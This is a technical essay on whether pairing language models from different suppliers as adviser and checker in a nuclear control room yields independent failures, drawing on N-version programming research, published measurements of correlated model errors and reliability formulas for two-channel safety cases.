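Hildebrandt's rule requires different foundation models for credited functions because he expects different models to make different mistakes. To some extent they do, but a checker running on a different model protects the plant only against the adviser's mistakes that it doesn't share, and we can't tell how many those are from the supplier's name. Researchers have measured how often mistakes are shared between conventional programs and, more recently, between language models.

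### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Supporters of N-version programming assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other.

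Knight and Leveson admitted a program to their experiment once it passed 200 random test cases. They gave each program a different set of cases, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, and in some cases eight failed at once.

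These are the 27 programs that Littlewood and his co-authors later used to compare one version with several. If programs with the same average failure rate failed independently, at least two out of three would fail on about 1.5 cases in a million (3 × 0.0007²). The actual figure was about 40 in a million. Voting among three programs therefore made failures about 19 times rarer, rather than the almost 500 times expected under independence.

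Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone still make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When asked which parts they had found hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students blamed it on a casual development process and inadequate testing. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted faults in the code, whereas independence is about failures in use. Two programs can contain different faults in unrelated parts of the code and still fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs, so its results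 could not confirm independence.

A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, then examined 20 programs developed by a method close to the one UCLA favoured, and it also rejected independence. This finding is the best answer to the complaint about method, although nobody has shown that every method would give the same result. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they studied.

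Better separation between the teams might not have helped much either. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent the faults that cause correlated failures. Language models have made the question practical again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that each costs so little to produce. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share its typical mistakes.

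### What it means for two models to err together

Studies of language models use several measures of shared error, whose values are not comparable. An invented example shows the differences. Two models answer the same 100 questions, each with one right and three wrong options, and each model gets 80 right. Both are wrong on 12 questions, and on 8 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Result for this pair | Result if the models erred independently and chose wrong options at random |
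|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the models' right and wrong answers | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same wrong option, when both are wrong | 8 of 12, or 67 percent | 33 percent |
| Same wrong option, when at least one is wrong | 8 of 28, or 29 percent | About 4 percent |
| Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement | 0.42 | 0 |

Which measure matters depends on how the owner uses the second model. Suppose two procedure advisers answer separately and a program compares the procedure numbers. Of the first adviser's 20 errors, the comparison misses only the 8 where both name the same wrong procedure. If they name different wrong procedures, the crew still learns that something is wrong. An action checker can only object or not object, so any wrong action it misjudges gets through.

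### Measurements across suppliers

The largest study here is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They analysed answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards and looked at cases where both models in a pair were wrong:

- On Helm, which Stanford runs, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices.
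- On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by choosing at random. Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are more plausible than others, so it doesn't prove that the models work alike internally. The cause hardly matters to a plant owner, because an error that both models make defeats the check.

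Kim and colleagues then estimated how much sharing a supplier adds to this agreement when other characteristics are equal. It added about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, added about 8 points on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models from different suppliers. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different suppliers still chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time.

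One pair of models on Helm shows that supplier names can be misleading. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. An owner who bought them as a diverse pair would have gained almost nothing on these questions. ONR's advice to look for shared subcontractors is sensible, but in a case like this the owner might learn more from testing the models than from reading the suppliers' documents.

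More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for supplier and architecture. They suggest that newer models may be converging. Part of the effect could also arise because, as models improve, their remaining errors are concentrated on the hardest questions and on questions where the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, researchers count a shared error.

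Better models can have more highly correlated errors and still fail together less often. Suppose two older models each get 30 questions in 100 wrong, 15 of them in common, while two newer models each get 5 wrong, 4 in common. The newer pair is safer, with 4 joint errors instead of 15. But the second model in the newer pair avoids only one in five of the first model's errors, compared with half in the older pair. The owner should choose the newer pair but claim less credit for using the second model to check the first.

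Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. This task resembles giving advice more than an exam does. The models tended to depart from a human's ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. Such ratings are subjective, so some of these shared "errors" may be the human's.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, is the agreement beyond chance in the table:

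CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. In the example, both models would be right 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and would choose the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), for a total of 65.3 percent. The observed agreement is 80 percent, because both models get 72 questions right and choose the same wrong option on 8. CAPA is therefore (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A negative value would mean that the models agree less often than independent ones. Where possible, Goel and colleagues use the probability a model gives each option instead of its final choice, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if they choose different options.

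CAPA adjusts for models' accuracy because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. But it still counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures general similarity better than it predicts joint failure.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent against 41 percent. The judges also favored similar models from other families, so a checker from another supplier can also be too lenient.

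*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from five suppliers on everyday calculations rather than exam questions, with 500 tasks in fields such as physics, health and finance. The models got between 45 and 63 percent right. The correlation between pairs of models in whether they answered correctly ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

The highest correlation, 0.65, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, and DeepSeek V3.2, from a Chinese company. DeepSeek was wrong on 48 percent of all tasks, and the correlation implies that it was wrong on about 77 percent of the tasks that Claude got wrong. For the least correlated pair, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the corresponding figures are 37 percent and 55 percent. In both pairs, one model avoided some of the other's errors, but many fewer than its overall accuracy would suggest.

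These figures may not apply to control-room work. Several of the researchers work for a calculator company, which supplied the tasks and answers, and the marking was strict. About a third of the errors were rounding or precision errors, and another third were calculation mistakes. An ordinary calculator is a better check for errors like these than another language model.

### Choosing a pair that differs

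Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others, so an owner might try to identify such a pair in advance. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to do this with 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. Each model wrote about 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and they measured how well two models' answers compressed together.

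A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts have patterns in common, the program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs alone. The distance between two texts is

(size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

with all sizes measured after compression. Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they take 520 bytes together, the distance is 0.24, and they have much in common. If they take 880 bytes, it is 0.96, and they have almost nothing in common.

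Two texts can also seem close just because they use similar characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distance that the distances between scrambled answers did not explain. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity, an estimate of how differently two models produce text.

They then compared each pair's diversity with how often the pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. More diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation was −0.22 (95 percent interval −0.31 to −0.12) after adjusting for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though only four of the individual results ruled out zero.

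The rate of shared wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 in the least diverse group of model pairs and 0.086 in the most diverse group. Differences in meaning alone did not predict this rate, which was about 0.14 whether or not a pair's answers meant similar things. An owner who gets different-sounding advice from two models therefore can't infer much about whether they make the same mistakes.

Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement partly from how often other models chose each wrong answer, which accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Their estimate does not fully account for hard questions, which can make two models fail together even if they have nothing else in common. Even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

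A correlation of −0.22 is also too weak to justify safety credit. The method needs no access to the models' internal workings, so an owner could use it to shortlist models, but would then have to test the shortlisted pairs on the plant's own tasks. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system built from more diverse models is more reliable.

### Four cheaper remedies, re-examined

Hildebrandt rejects random seeds, step-by-step reasoning, different reference documents and fine-tuned variants as remedies for using a shared model. Nuclear AI Wiki gives reasons for this but no measurements, and evidence from other sources is better for some of the four than for others.

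His argument is strongest for fine-tuned variants. Kim and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models on Helm, one of which handles images as well as text, and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. This would make sense if Meta built the image model on a closely related text model. This is only one pair, and other variants may differ more, but an owner should not assume that further training has removed the original model's errors.

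Whether two runs of the same model with different random seeds fail independently depends on how the model's errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong. A second run repeats, on average, one in ten of the first run's errors if every question carries the same risk, and all of them if the model always fails on the same questions. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the randomness settings and the prompts did not make a model's output less uniform, but that work studied variety, not errors. An owner could find out where a model falls by running each test case ten times. A second run will often catch an error that appears in two runs out of ten, but not one that appears in all ten.

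Hildebrandt's argument against step-by-step reasoning is weaker, because the same model can make different errors under different instructions. *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024) cites an experiment in which writing out the reasoning raised a model's score on school mathematics from 18 to 57 percent. A checker that reasons in steps could therefore catch many mistakes by an adviser that answers immediately. The benefit disappears if both reason in steps, and reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

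Using different documents helps when the adviser's error came from its documents, for example because a procedure was out of date. It is not known how often that happens in a control room. The leaderboard studies don't show this because they test every model on the same self-contained questions.

### The evidence for "no additional safety margin"

Hildebrandt also claims that using the same model as a checker adds no safety margin. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Epistemic Independence* cites two experiments to support this claim, but neither measures whether different base models make independent errors.

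The first is Sreedhar and Chilton's. The wiki reports that separate model instances achieved 88 percent accuracy on tasks where a single model playing several roles achieved 50 percent. The task was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a dollar and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Sreedhar and Chilton wanted to know whether language models play as people do, for example by rejecting an insulting offer. They told the simulated players to be either fair or greedy, and ran 40 games of five rounds in each of two arrangements:

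- One GPT-4 model wrote the strategies for both players and then played out the whole game. Its games matched human behaviour 50 percent of the time.
- Two separate GPT-4 agents played against each other, each with its own instructions and memory. Their games matched human behaviour 87.5 percent of the time.

So "accuracy" here means resemblance to human players. More importantly, both arrangements used the same model, so the experiment did not test whether adding a different one helps. The single agent often left gaps in its strategies, perhaps because it had to write two at once. If anything, the result suggests that separate agents on one model can do better than one agent with two roles, which counts slightly against Hildebrandt's claim.

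The wiki cites the other experiment, from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), as evidence that debate between copies of one model suppresses independence. Teams of three agents worked on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. Each agent proposed a solution, discussed each character with its teammates and could then change its answer. The team decided by majority vote.

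Agents often gave in to a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite corrected itself in only 3.6 percent of such cases, compared with 34.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0 percent for GPT-5 mini, both stronger models. All three were tested only in teams that mixed different models, so the pressure to conform existed in diverse teams too, and the figures are not evidence that a shared model caused it.

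Wu and colleagues compared mixed teams with teams of identical agents. Among strong models, diversity brought modest but consistent gains. The models' ability mattered more, and the best agent in a team largely set the limit on what the team could do. They did not measure how often two models made the same error before seeing each other's answers, which an owner would need to know.

Their findings do support Hildebrandt's decision in *Scenario 4* to withhold the first agent's recommendation from the second, because discussion can spread an error even between different models.

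Lu, Teehan and colleagues provide better experimental evidence on same-model checking. They found that checking helped least when a model checked itself, which supports a low estimate of the benefit, but not zero.

### From exam questions to a rare leak

Even perfect benchmark measurements would leave an owner unsure how two models behave during an accident, because the average hides the cases that matter most. Suppose engineers test the adviser on 990 familiar plant events and 10 unusual ones, and it is wrong on 20 of the familiar events and 8 of the unusual ones. The checker, which runs on a different model, catches 16 of the 20 errors on familiar events but only 1 of the 8 on unusual events. Its overall rate of 61 percent (17 of 28) looks useful because most of the errors were on familiar events.

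These numbers are invented, but we have good reason to expect something similar, because if little text exists about a certain kind of accident, every developer's training data will contain little about it. Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes on the same hard parts of their problem, and unusual accidents may be the hard part for language models.

Testing can't easily rule out correlated failure, because joint failures of reliable systems are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when software must be extremely reliable. Suppose the adviser and the checker each fail in one leak in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail in one leak in a million. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the joint failure rate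 is that low would take about three million simulated leaks without a joint failure, and the simulations would have to resemble real leaks.

The owner could realistically support the more modest claim that the checker catches nine in ten of the adviser's errors. This would take about 30 real errors by the adviser if the checker catches them all, or 46 if it misses one. If the adviser errs once in a thousand cases, collecting 30 errors takes about 30,000 cases. A simulator could produce that many cases, but the result would apply only to the kinds of event that the engineers chose to simulate.

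Benchmarks also leave out causes of joint failure that lie outside the models. Researchers give both models the same clean question, but a control-room tool may receive a faulty sensor reading or an incomplete alarm list. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons of agents should cover the complete configuration, including instructions, memory and tools.

### A study that could settle the question

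The most useful study would take place on a plant simulator, where engineers set the fault themselves and therefore know which actions are wrong. It would need at least two models of similar ability from different suppliers, here called A and B, and each would serve as both adviser and checker:

1. Both models advise on many thousands of simulated events, including unusual combinations of faults. The researchers collect the wrong actions that follow from each model's advice.
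2. Both models check all these wrong actions, mixed with correct ones, without seeing the adviser's reasoning.
3. The researchers repeat the same-model checks with each of the cheaper remedies: a second run, step-by-step reasoning, different documents and a fine-tuned variant. A conventional rule-based program checks the same actions for comparison.
4. The researchers report the errors caught and the needless objections, with separate figures for familiar and unusual events.

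Testing each model in both roles would show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a better one. Suppose A catches 40 percent of its own errors and 70 percent of B's, while B catches 40 percent of its own and 70 percent of A's. Each model is then better at checking the other than at checking itself, which is the benefit that Hildebrandt's rule assumes. If B instead catches 70 percent of both models' errors and A catches only 40 percent, B is the better checker, and an owner could run both functions on B without losing anything. If one of the cheaper remedies raised same-model checking to nearly 70 percent, the case for buying a second model would be weak.

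The figures for unusual events should count most. If a different model caught many more errors than the same model on familiar events but hardly any more on unusual ones, it would still help in daily work but add little in the accidents for which the safety case needs it.

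## How much credit a second model can earn

After measuring how often two models fail together, an owner still has to turn the result into a claim for the safety case. Suppose a control room has two procedure advisers on models from different suppliers, and each fails on 2 percent of demands, where a demand is one plant event that calls for advice. They cannot both fail more often than either one does, so the joint failure rate lies between zero and 2 percent. At 2 percent, the second model adds nothing. If the failures are independent, the rate is 0.04 percent, and the pair fails one-fiftieth as often as one model.

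An owner who wants credit for the second model has to justify a figure in that range. The numbers for these two advisers are illustrative because nobody has measured such a pair in a control room.

### Joint failure as a product plus a covariance

Give each model a score of 1 on every demand where it fails and 0 on every other demand. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both fail, so the average of this product over all demands is the joint failure probability. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a term called the covariance:

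P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they coincide more often than that. Littlewood and colleagues derive the equation for two specific programs, but it holds for any two components that either succeed or fail on a demand. If both models have the same failure probability *p* and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, it becomes

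P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.4, the two advisers fail together on 0.0004 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.00824 of demands, or 0.824 percent. The pair then fails about 2.4 times less often than one model, compared with fifty times less often if their failures were independent.

| Correlation between failures | Both models fail | Improvement over one model |
|---|---|---|
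| 0 | 0.04 percent | 50-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.24 percent | 8.5-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.43 percent | 4.6-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.82 percent | 2.4-fold |
| 0.65 | 1.31 percent | 1.5-fold |

Most of the benefit of a second model disappears at quite low correlations. Herambourg and colleagues found correlations between 0.38 and 0.65 on everyday calculations. Their models were wrong on roughly half the tasks, so the figures may not carry over to models that are wrong on 2 percent.

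However reliable two models are, adding the second cuts the failure rate by at most a factor of 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. When each model's failure probability *p* is small, *p*² is negligible and the chance that both fail is about *ρp*. If the correlation is 0.4, the limit is 2.5, so two models that each fail on one demand in a thousand would fail together on about one in 2,500. An owner who multiplied their failure rates would claim one in a million, which is 400 times too optimistic, and at the same correlation this error grows as the models improve.

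### Why separate development does not give independent failures

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation of why programs fail together even when their developers never communicate. It starts from the difficulty of a demand, which they defined as the chance that a program fails on it when we pick the program at random from all those that a development process might have produced. If the difficulty is *θ*, two independently developed programs both fail on that demand with probability *θ*². Averaged over all demands, this gives

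P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the probability that both models fail if their failures are independent. Variance is never negative, so the true probability is at least that high, and it equals the first term only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose one plant event in twenty is unusual, and each of two models fails on 40 percent of unusual events and never on familiar ones. Each model then fails on 2 percent of all events (0.05 × 0.4). On unusual events the two fail independently, so both are wrong 16 percent of the time. Over all events, they fail together 0.8 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.16). This is twenty times the 0.04 percent expected if their failures were independent over all events, and close to what a correlation of 0.4 would give. The failures are correlated even though neither model copied the other, because if one has failed,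 the event must be unusual, and the chance that the other has also failed rises from 2 percent to 40 percent.

The gap between a pair's actual failure rate and the rate expected under independence can be much wider. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58 percent of demands and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37 percent. Multiplying the single-program rates would have given 0.0034 percent.

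Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs from different development processes, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative if programs from one process tend to handle the demands on which programs from the other tend to fail.

In the same example, suppose half of the unusual events are electrical faults and half are coolant leaks. Models from process A fail on 70 percent of the electrical faults and 10 percent of the leaks, and models from process B do the reverse. Each model still fails on 2 percent of all events. Two models from process A fail together on 1.25 percent of all events, but a model from A and a model from B fail together on only 0.35 percent. If A's models failed only on electrical faults and B's only on leaks, a model from A and a model from B would never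 fail together.

This is the best theoretical argument for Hildebrandt's rule, because it explains how a different model could be worth more than another copy of an equally good one. It also requires that different events be hard for the two models, which using different suppliers doesn't guarantee. Two models trained on much the same public text may not meet this condition. A program that calculates pressures and flows from physical laws may differ more from either model than the models differ from each other.

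An owner also cannot assume a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no way to justify the assumption in a real application. The covariance was positive for the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Both theories assume that the developers work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, consider developers who do not, for example because they share textbooks or receive the same corrections to a specification. A shared correction removes a mistake that both teams might have made, but it may also lead both to the same new misunderstanding. Two AI suppliers that train on the same improved set of procedures could each make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.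 The owner would probably still be better off, but could claim less credit for the second model.

The theories also describe averages over all the programs that might have been written, but an owner has only one pair. Salako and Strigini point out that in some pairs no demand makes both versions fail, while in others one version fails every time the other does. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three programs was far more reliable on average than a single program, yet some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give an owner a good reason not to multiply the two versions' failure probabilities, but they don't provide a figure to use instead.

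### What the crew would see

The joint failure rate does not yet say how many wrong answers reach the crew undetected, because two advisers can both be wrong and still contradict each other. Suppose that they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of their joint failures, and that a simple program compares the procedure numbers. With a correlation of 0.4, 100,000 demands would divide as follows:

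| Outcome | Demands | What the comparison reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 96,824 | Agreement |
| One right and one wrong | 2,352 | Disagreement |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 330 | Disagreement |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 494 | Agreement |

With two advisers, about 0.49 percent of demands produce a wrong answer that nobody notices, compared with 2 percent for one adviser. This is a fourfold improvement, but the advisers disagree on about 2.7 percent of demands, and the supervisor has to resolve those disagreements. If the supervisor chooses a wrong procedure in one disagreement out of ten, errors get through on another 0.27 percent of demands. The total rises to about 0.76 percent, and the improvement over one adviser falls to about 2.6-fold.

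For an action checker, which can only object or stay silent, the relevant figure is the full 0.82 percent.

Some of the improvement may also be possible without a second model. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy tolerated 82 percent of software failures, because many depended on a temporary state of the machine. In a later experiment with Knight and Leveson's programs, Ammann and Knight repeated failed calculations with slightly altered inputs. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99 percent, depending on the fault.

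A language model may behave similarly when a user rewords a question. Suppose the first adviser's model fails on 2 percent of demands, and a second run with the question reworded avoids 30 percent of those failures, leaving the owner with a failure rate of 1.4 percent. If replacing the second run with a different model lowers the rate to 0.82 percent, the different model earns credit for a 1.7-fold improvement. The full 2.4-fold improvement, from 2 percent to 0.82 percent, includes the gain the owner already had from rewording the question.

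### The beta factor

To calculate the reliability of duplicated hardware, engineers often use the beta factor, the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. In the example, each model fails 2,000 times, and 824 of those failures are shared, so beta is about 0.41. Each model is right on 98 percent of all demands but on only 59 percent of those its partner gets wrong.

For hardware, engineers commonly estimate beta with a scoring method in IEC 61508-6, part of the main international standard on functional safety. It takes account of matters such as separation, diversity and maintenance, and normally gives values from about 0.5 to 10 percent. The advisers' figure of 41 percent is four times the top of this range. An owner who borrowed a hardware value of 5 percent would predict a joint failure rate of about 0.14 percent:

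0.05 × 0.02 + (0.95 × 0.02)² = 0.00136

The true rate in the example is six times higher. Hardware values aren't particularly relevant to language models anyway, because they reflect experience with heat, vibration, wear and maintenance mistakes. *Common Cause Failure* notes that neither the beta factor nor the more elaborate methods developed from it have an equivalent for language models.

The beta factor is still useful for examining a claim. The earlier safety case, in which an action checker catches nine in ten of the adviser's wrong actions, assumes a beta of 0.1. If the checker and the adviser each fail on 2 percent of demands, that beta requires a correlation between their failures of no more than about 0.08. A pair of models this different would be unusual by the standards of the published measurements, so a regulator could reasonably ask an owner who claims to have one for evidence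 about that pair.

Some engineers allow for dependence by assuming pessimistic failure rates for each channel and then multiplying them. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) sought to give this informal practice a mathematical basis. In the example, doubling both failure rates to 4 percent gives a product of 0.16 percent, which is still five times too low. To get the true figure, the owner would have to assume that each model fails on about 9 percent of demands, and nobody would know to choose 9 percent without already knowing the joint failure rate.

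### Testing the pair directly

An owner can avoid estimating the covariance by testing the two models as a single system and counting the demands on which both fail. If the true joint failure probability is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* demands without a joint failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.001, this chance falls below 5 percent after about 3,000 demands, so the owner needs about that many without a joint failure to support a claim of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. A claim of one in ten thousand requires about 30,000. In both cases, the demands must be representative of the events that the plant would face.

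Tests on this scale are possible. Littlewood and colleagues report that testers completed one for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where the required failure probability was one in ten thousand. A later study found that the plant's risk would still be tolerable at one in a thousand, and the regulator accepted that figure.

The two advisers would fail such a test, because 3,000 demands would produce about 25 joint failures. Their true joint rate is about one in 121, so the most the owner could hope to claim is about one in a hundred. Supporting that claim would take about 9,000 demands, because the true rate is so close to it. The safety case could then replace a failure rate of one in fifty for a single model with one in a hundred for the pair.

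Testing each model separately takes less effort than testing them together. It cannot establish how often both models fail at once, but it can show that a claimed rate is too low. The owner divides demands into types, such as familiar and unusual events, and measures how often each model fails on each type. For each type, the owner multiplies the two failure rates by the share of demands of that type, then adds up the results. In the example with 40 percent failures on unusual events, the sum is 0.8 percent. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could reject any claimed rate below this sum. The true rate is likely to be higher, because events of one type also vary in difficulty.

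The limit is useful for AI because it needs no joint testing and rules out the 0.04 percent that an owner would get from the overall failure rates. But it depends on a sensible choice of types. If the engineers do not realise that a combination of faults is hard for both models, they will group it with easier events and the limit will be too low.

### Why a diversity score cannot stand alone

Another approach is to score how different two systems are and require a minimum. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2010 research report also known as NUREG/CR-7007, contains a worksheet for this. It lists 25 ways in which two systems can differ, in seven groups: design, manufacturer, processing equipment, function, life cycle, signals and logic. The score takes four steps:

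1. The analyst marks which of the 25 differences are present.
2. Each difference earns points according to its rank within its group. In a group of four, the most effective earns 0.4 and the least effective 0.1.
3. The analyst multiplies each group's points by a weight. The weights run from 0.25 for manufacturer to 1.0 for design and depend on how often 15 existing designs and official positions used the differences in that group.
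4. The analyst adds up the results and divides by the average for those 15 cases, so a score of 1.0 is average.

The report proposes a score of 1.0 as the threshold for enough diversity. An example of a conventional reactor protection system scores 0.56, and two examples of diverse backup systems score 1.07 and 1.24.

The worksheet makes reviews more consistent, but its score has no known relation to how often two systems fail together. The weights rest on the assumption that engineers use the more effective differences more often, but engineers may also choose a difference because it is cheap, familiar or easy to explain to a regulator. The NRC's review guidance states that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not use it as the sole basis for claiming adequate diversity.

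The score could be seriously misleading for language models. Using a different design company, with its own designers and testers, earns about 0.18 of the 1.0 required. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 would earn this credit, although Kim and colleagues found that when both models got a question wrong, they nearly always gave the same wrong answer. The worksheet also has no entry for shared training text. Choosing a weight for one would require the same data on joint failures that the score was meant to replace.

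### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Multiplication can be valid if the second channel is of a very different kind. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system in which channel A is conventionally engineered and presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that they can plausibly claim it is perfect. They can't be certain, so they estimate the probability that it is not. The result is an upper limit:

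P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

The two channels never fail together if B is perfect, and the formula conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because whether B contains a fault does not depend on which demand defeats A. The covariance between the channels' failures therefore drops out of the calculation.

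Suppose channel A is one of the language models, which fails on 2 percent of demands, and engineers are 95 percent sure that a simple program is perfect. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent. This is about an eighth of the failure rate of the pair of language models, and the owner doesn't need to test the two channels together. If a second language model replaced the program, the formula would give no improvement over channel A alone. We already know that the second model fails on 2 percent of demands, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1.

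An independent guard is the obvious candidate for channel B. For the action checker, the guard might be a program that prevents one particular valve from closing while the pump behind it is running. Engineers could examine every combination of valve and pump states and might even prove the program correct. The owner could then use the formula for that one hazard, provided the guard can stop the action regardless of the model's output. The formula would not cover other valves, or a faulty sensor that reports the pump as stopped. Nor could it be used for the procedure adviser when the readings are ambiguous, because no simple program can identify the right procedure.

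The engineers' doubts about the two channels may also be linked. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, is part of a line of research that tries to overcome the remaining difficulties of dependence in such systems. The engineers might, for example, think it equally likely that the plant documents behind both channels are good or poor. If the documents are good, A fails on 1 percent of demands and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. If they are poor, the figures are 3 percent and 9 percent. The averages are 2 percent and 5 percent, which again multiply to 0.1 percent, but averaging the limit over the two cases gives 0.14 percent. Multiplying the averages causes only a modest error here, and the engineers can avoid it by considering the two cases separately.

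### Requiring a second model without claiming a number

The benefit of adding a second language model can therefore seldom be bounded tightly enough to claim much credit. The owner can still have good reasons to use both. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a second version only halves the average failure probability, from one in a thousand to one in two thousand, but the bound that the owner can state with 99 percent confidence improves tenfold, from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. This happens if good versions share a few faults while the additional faults of bad versions are scattered across different demands. The second version then mainly protects the owner against having bought an unusually poor first one. Owners who cannot inspect how a supplier trained its model may value that protection even if they cannot quantify it.

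Nuclear regulation already allows this kind of reasoning for conventional systems. The NRC has no failure rate for digital common-cause failures, yet it lets applicants address them with diverse equipment, supported by a documented engineering argument. A safety case could treat a second model the same way, describing it as an additional defence and explaining which shared errors it might catch, but leaving it out of the risk calculation. For the two advisers, that calculation would use a failure rate of 2 percent, as if there were only one adviser, and the plant's other barriers would have to make the risk acceptable at that rate.

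A qualitative requirement for a second model makes sense where a joint failure could do serious harm, the two models are of similar ability and the crew can deal safely with disagreements. It makes less sense where the crew would have to resolve a disagreement during a fast leak, or where the same money would buy a simple guard that could earn numerical credit. If the safety case still depends on the checker catching nine in ten wrong actions, the owner needs evidence that it does or another barrier in its place, even if the second model is called a qualitative defence.

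The most valuable evidence would be a count of the representative events on which both models in the specific pair fail. A log of disagreements from daily operation can't replace this count, because the 494 cases in which both advisers give the same wrong answer look like successes. The owner would have to revisit every event, including those where the models agreed, after engineers had established what happened.

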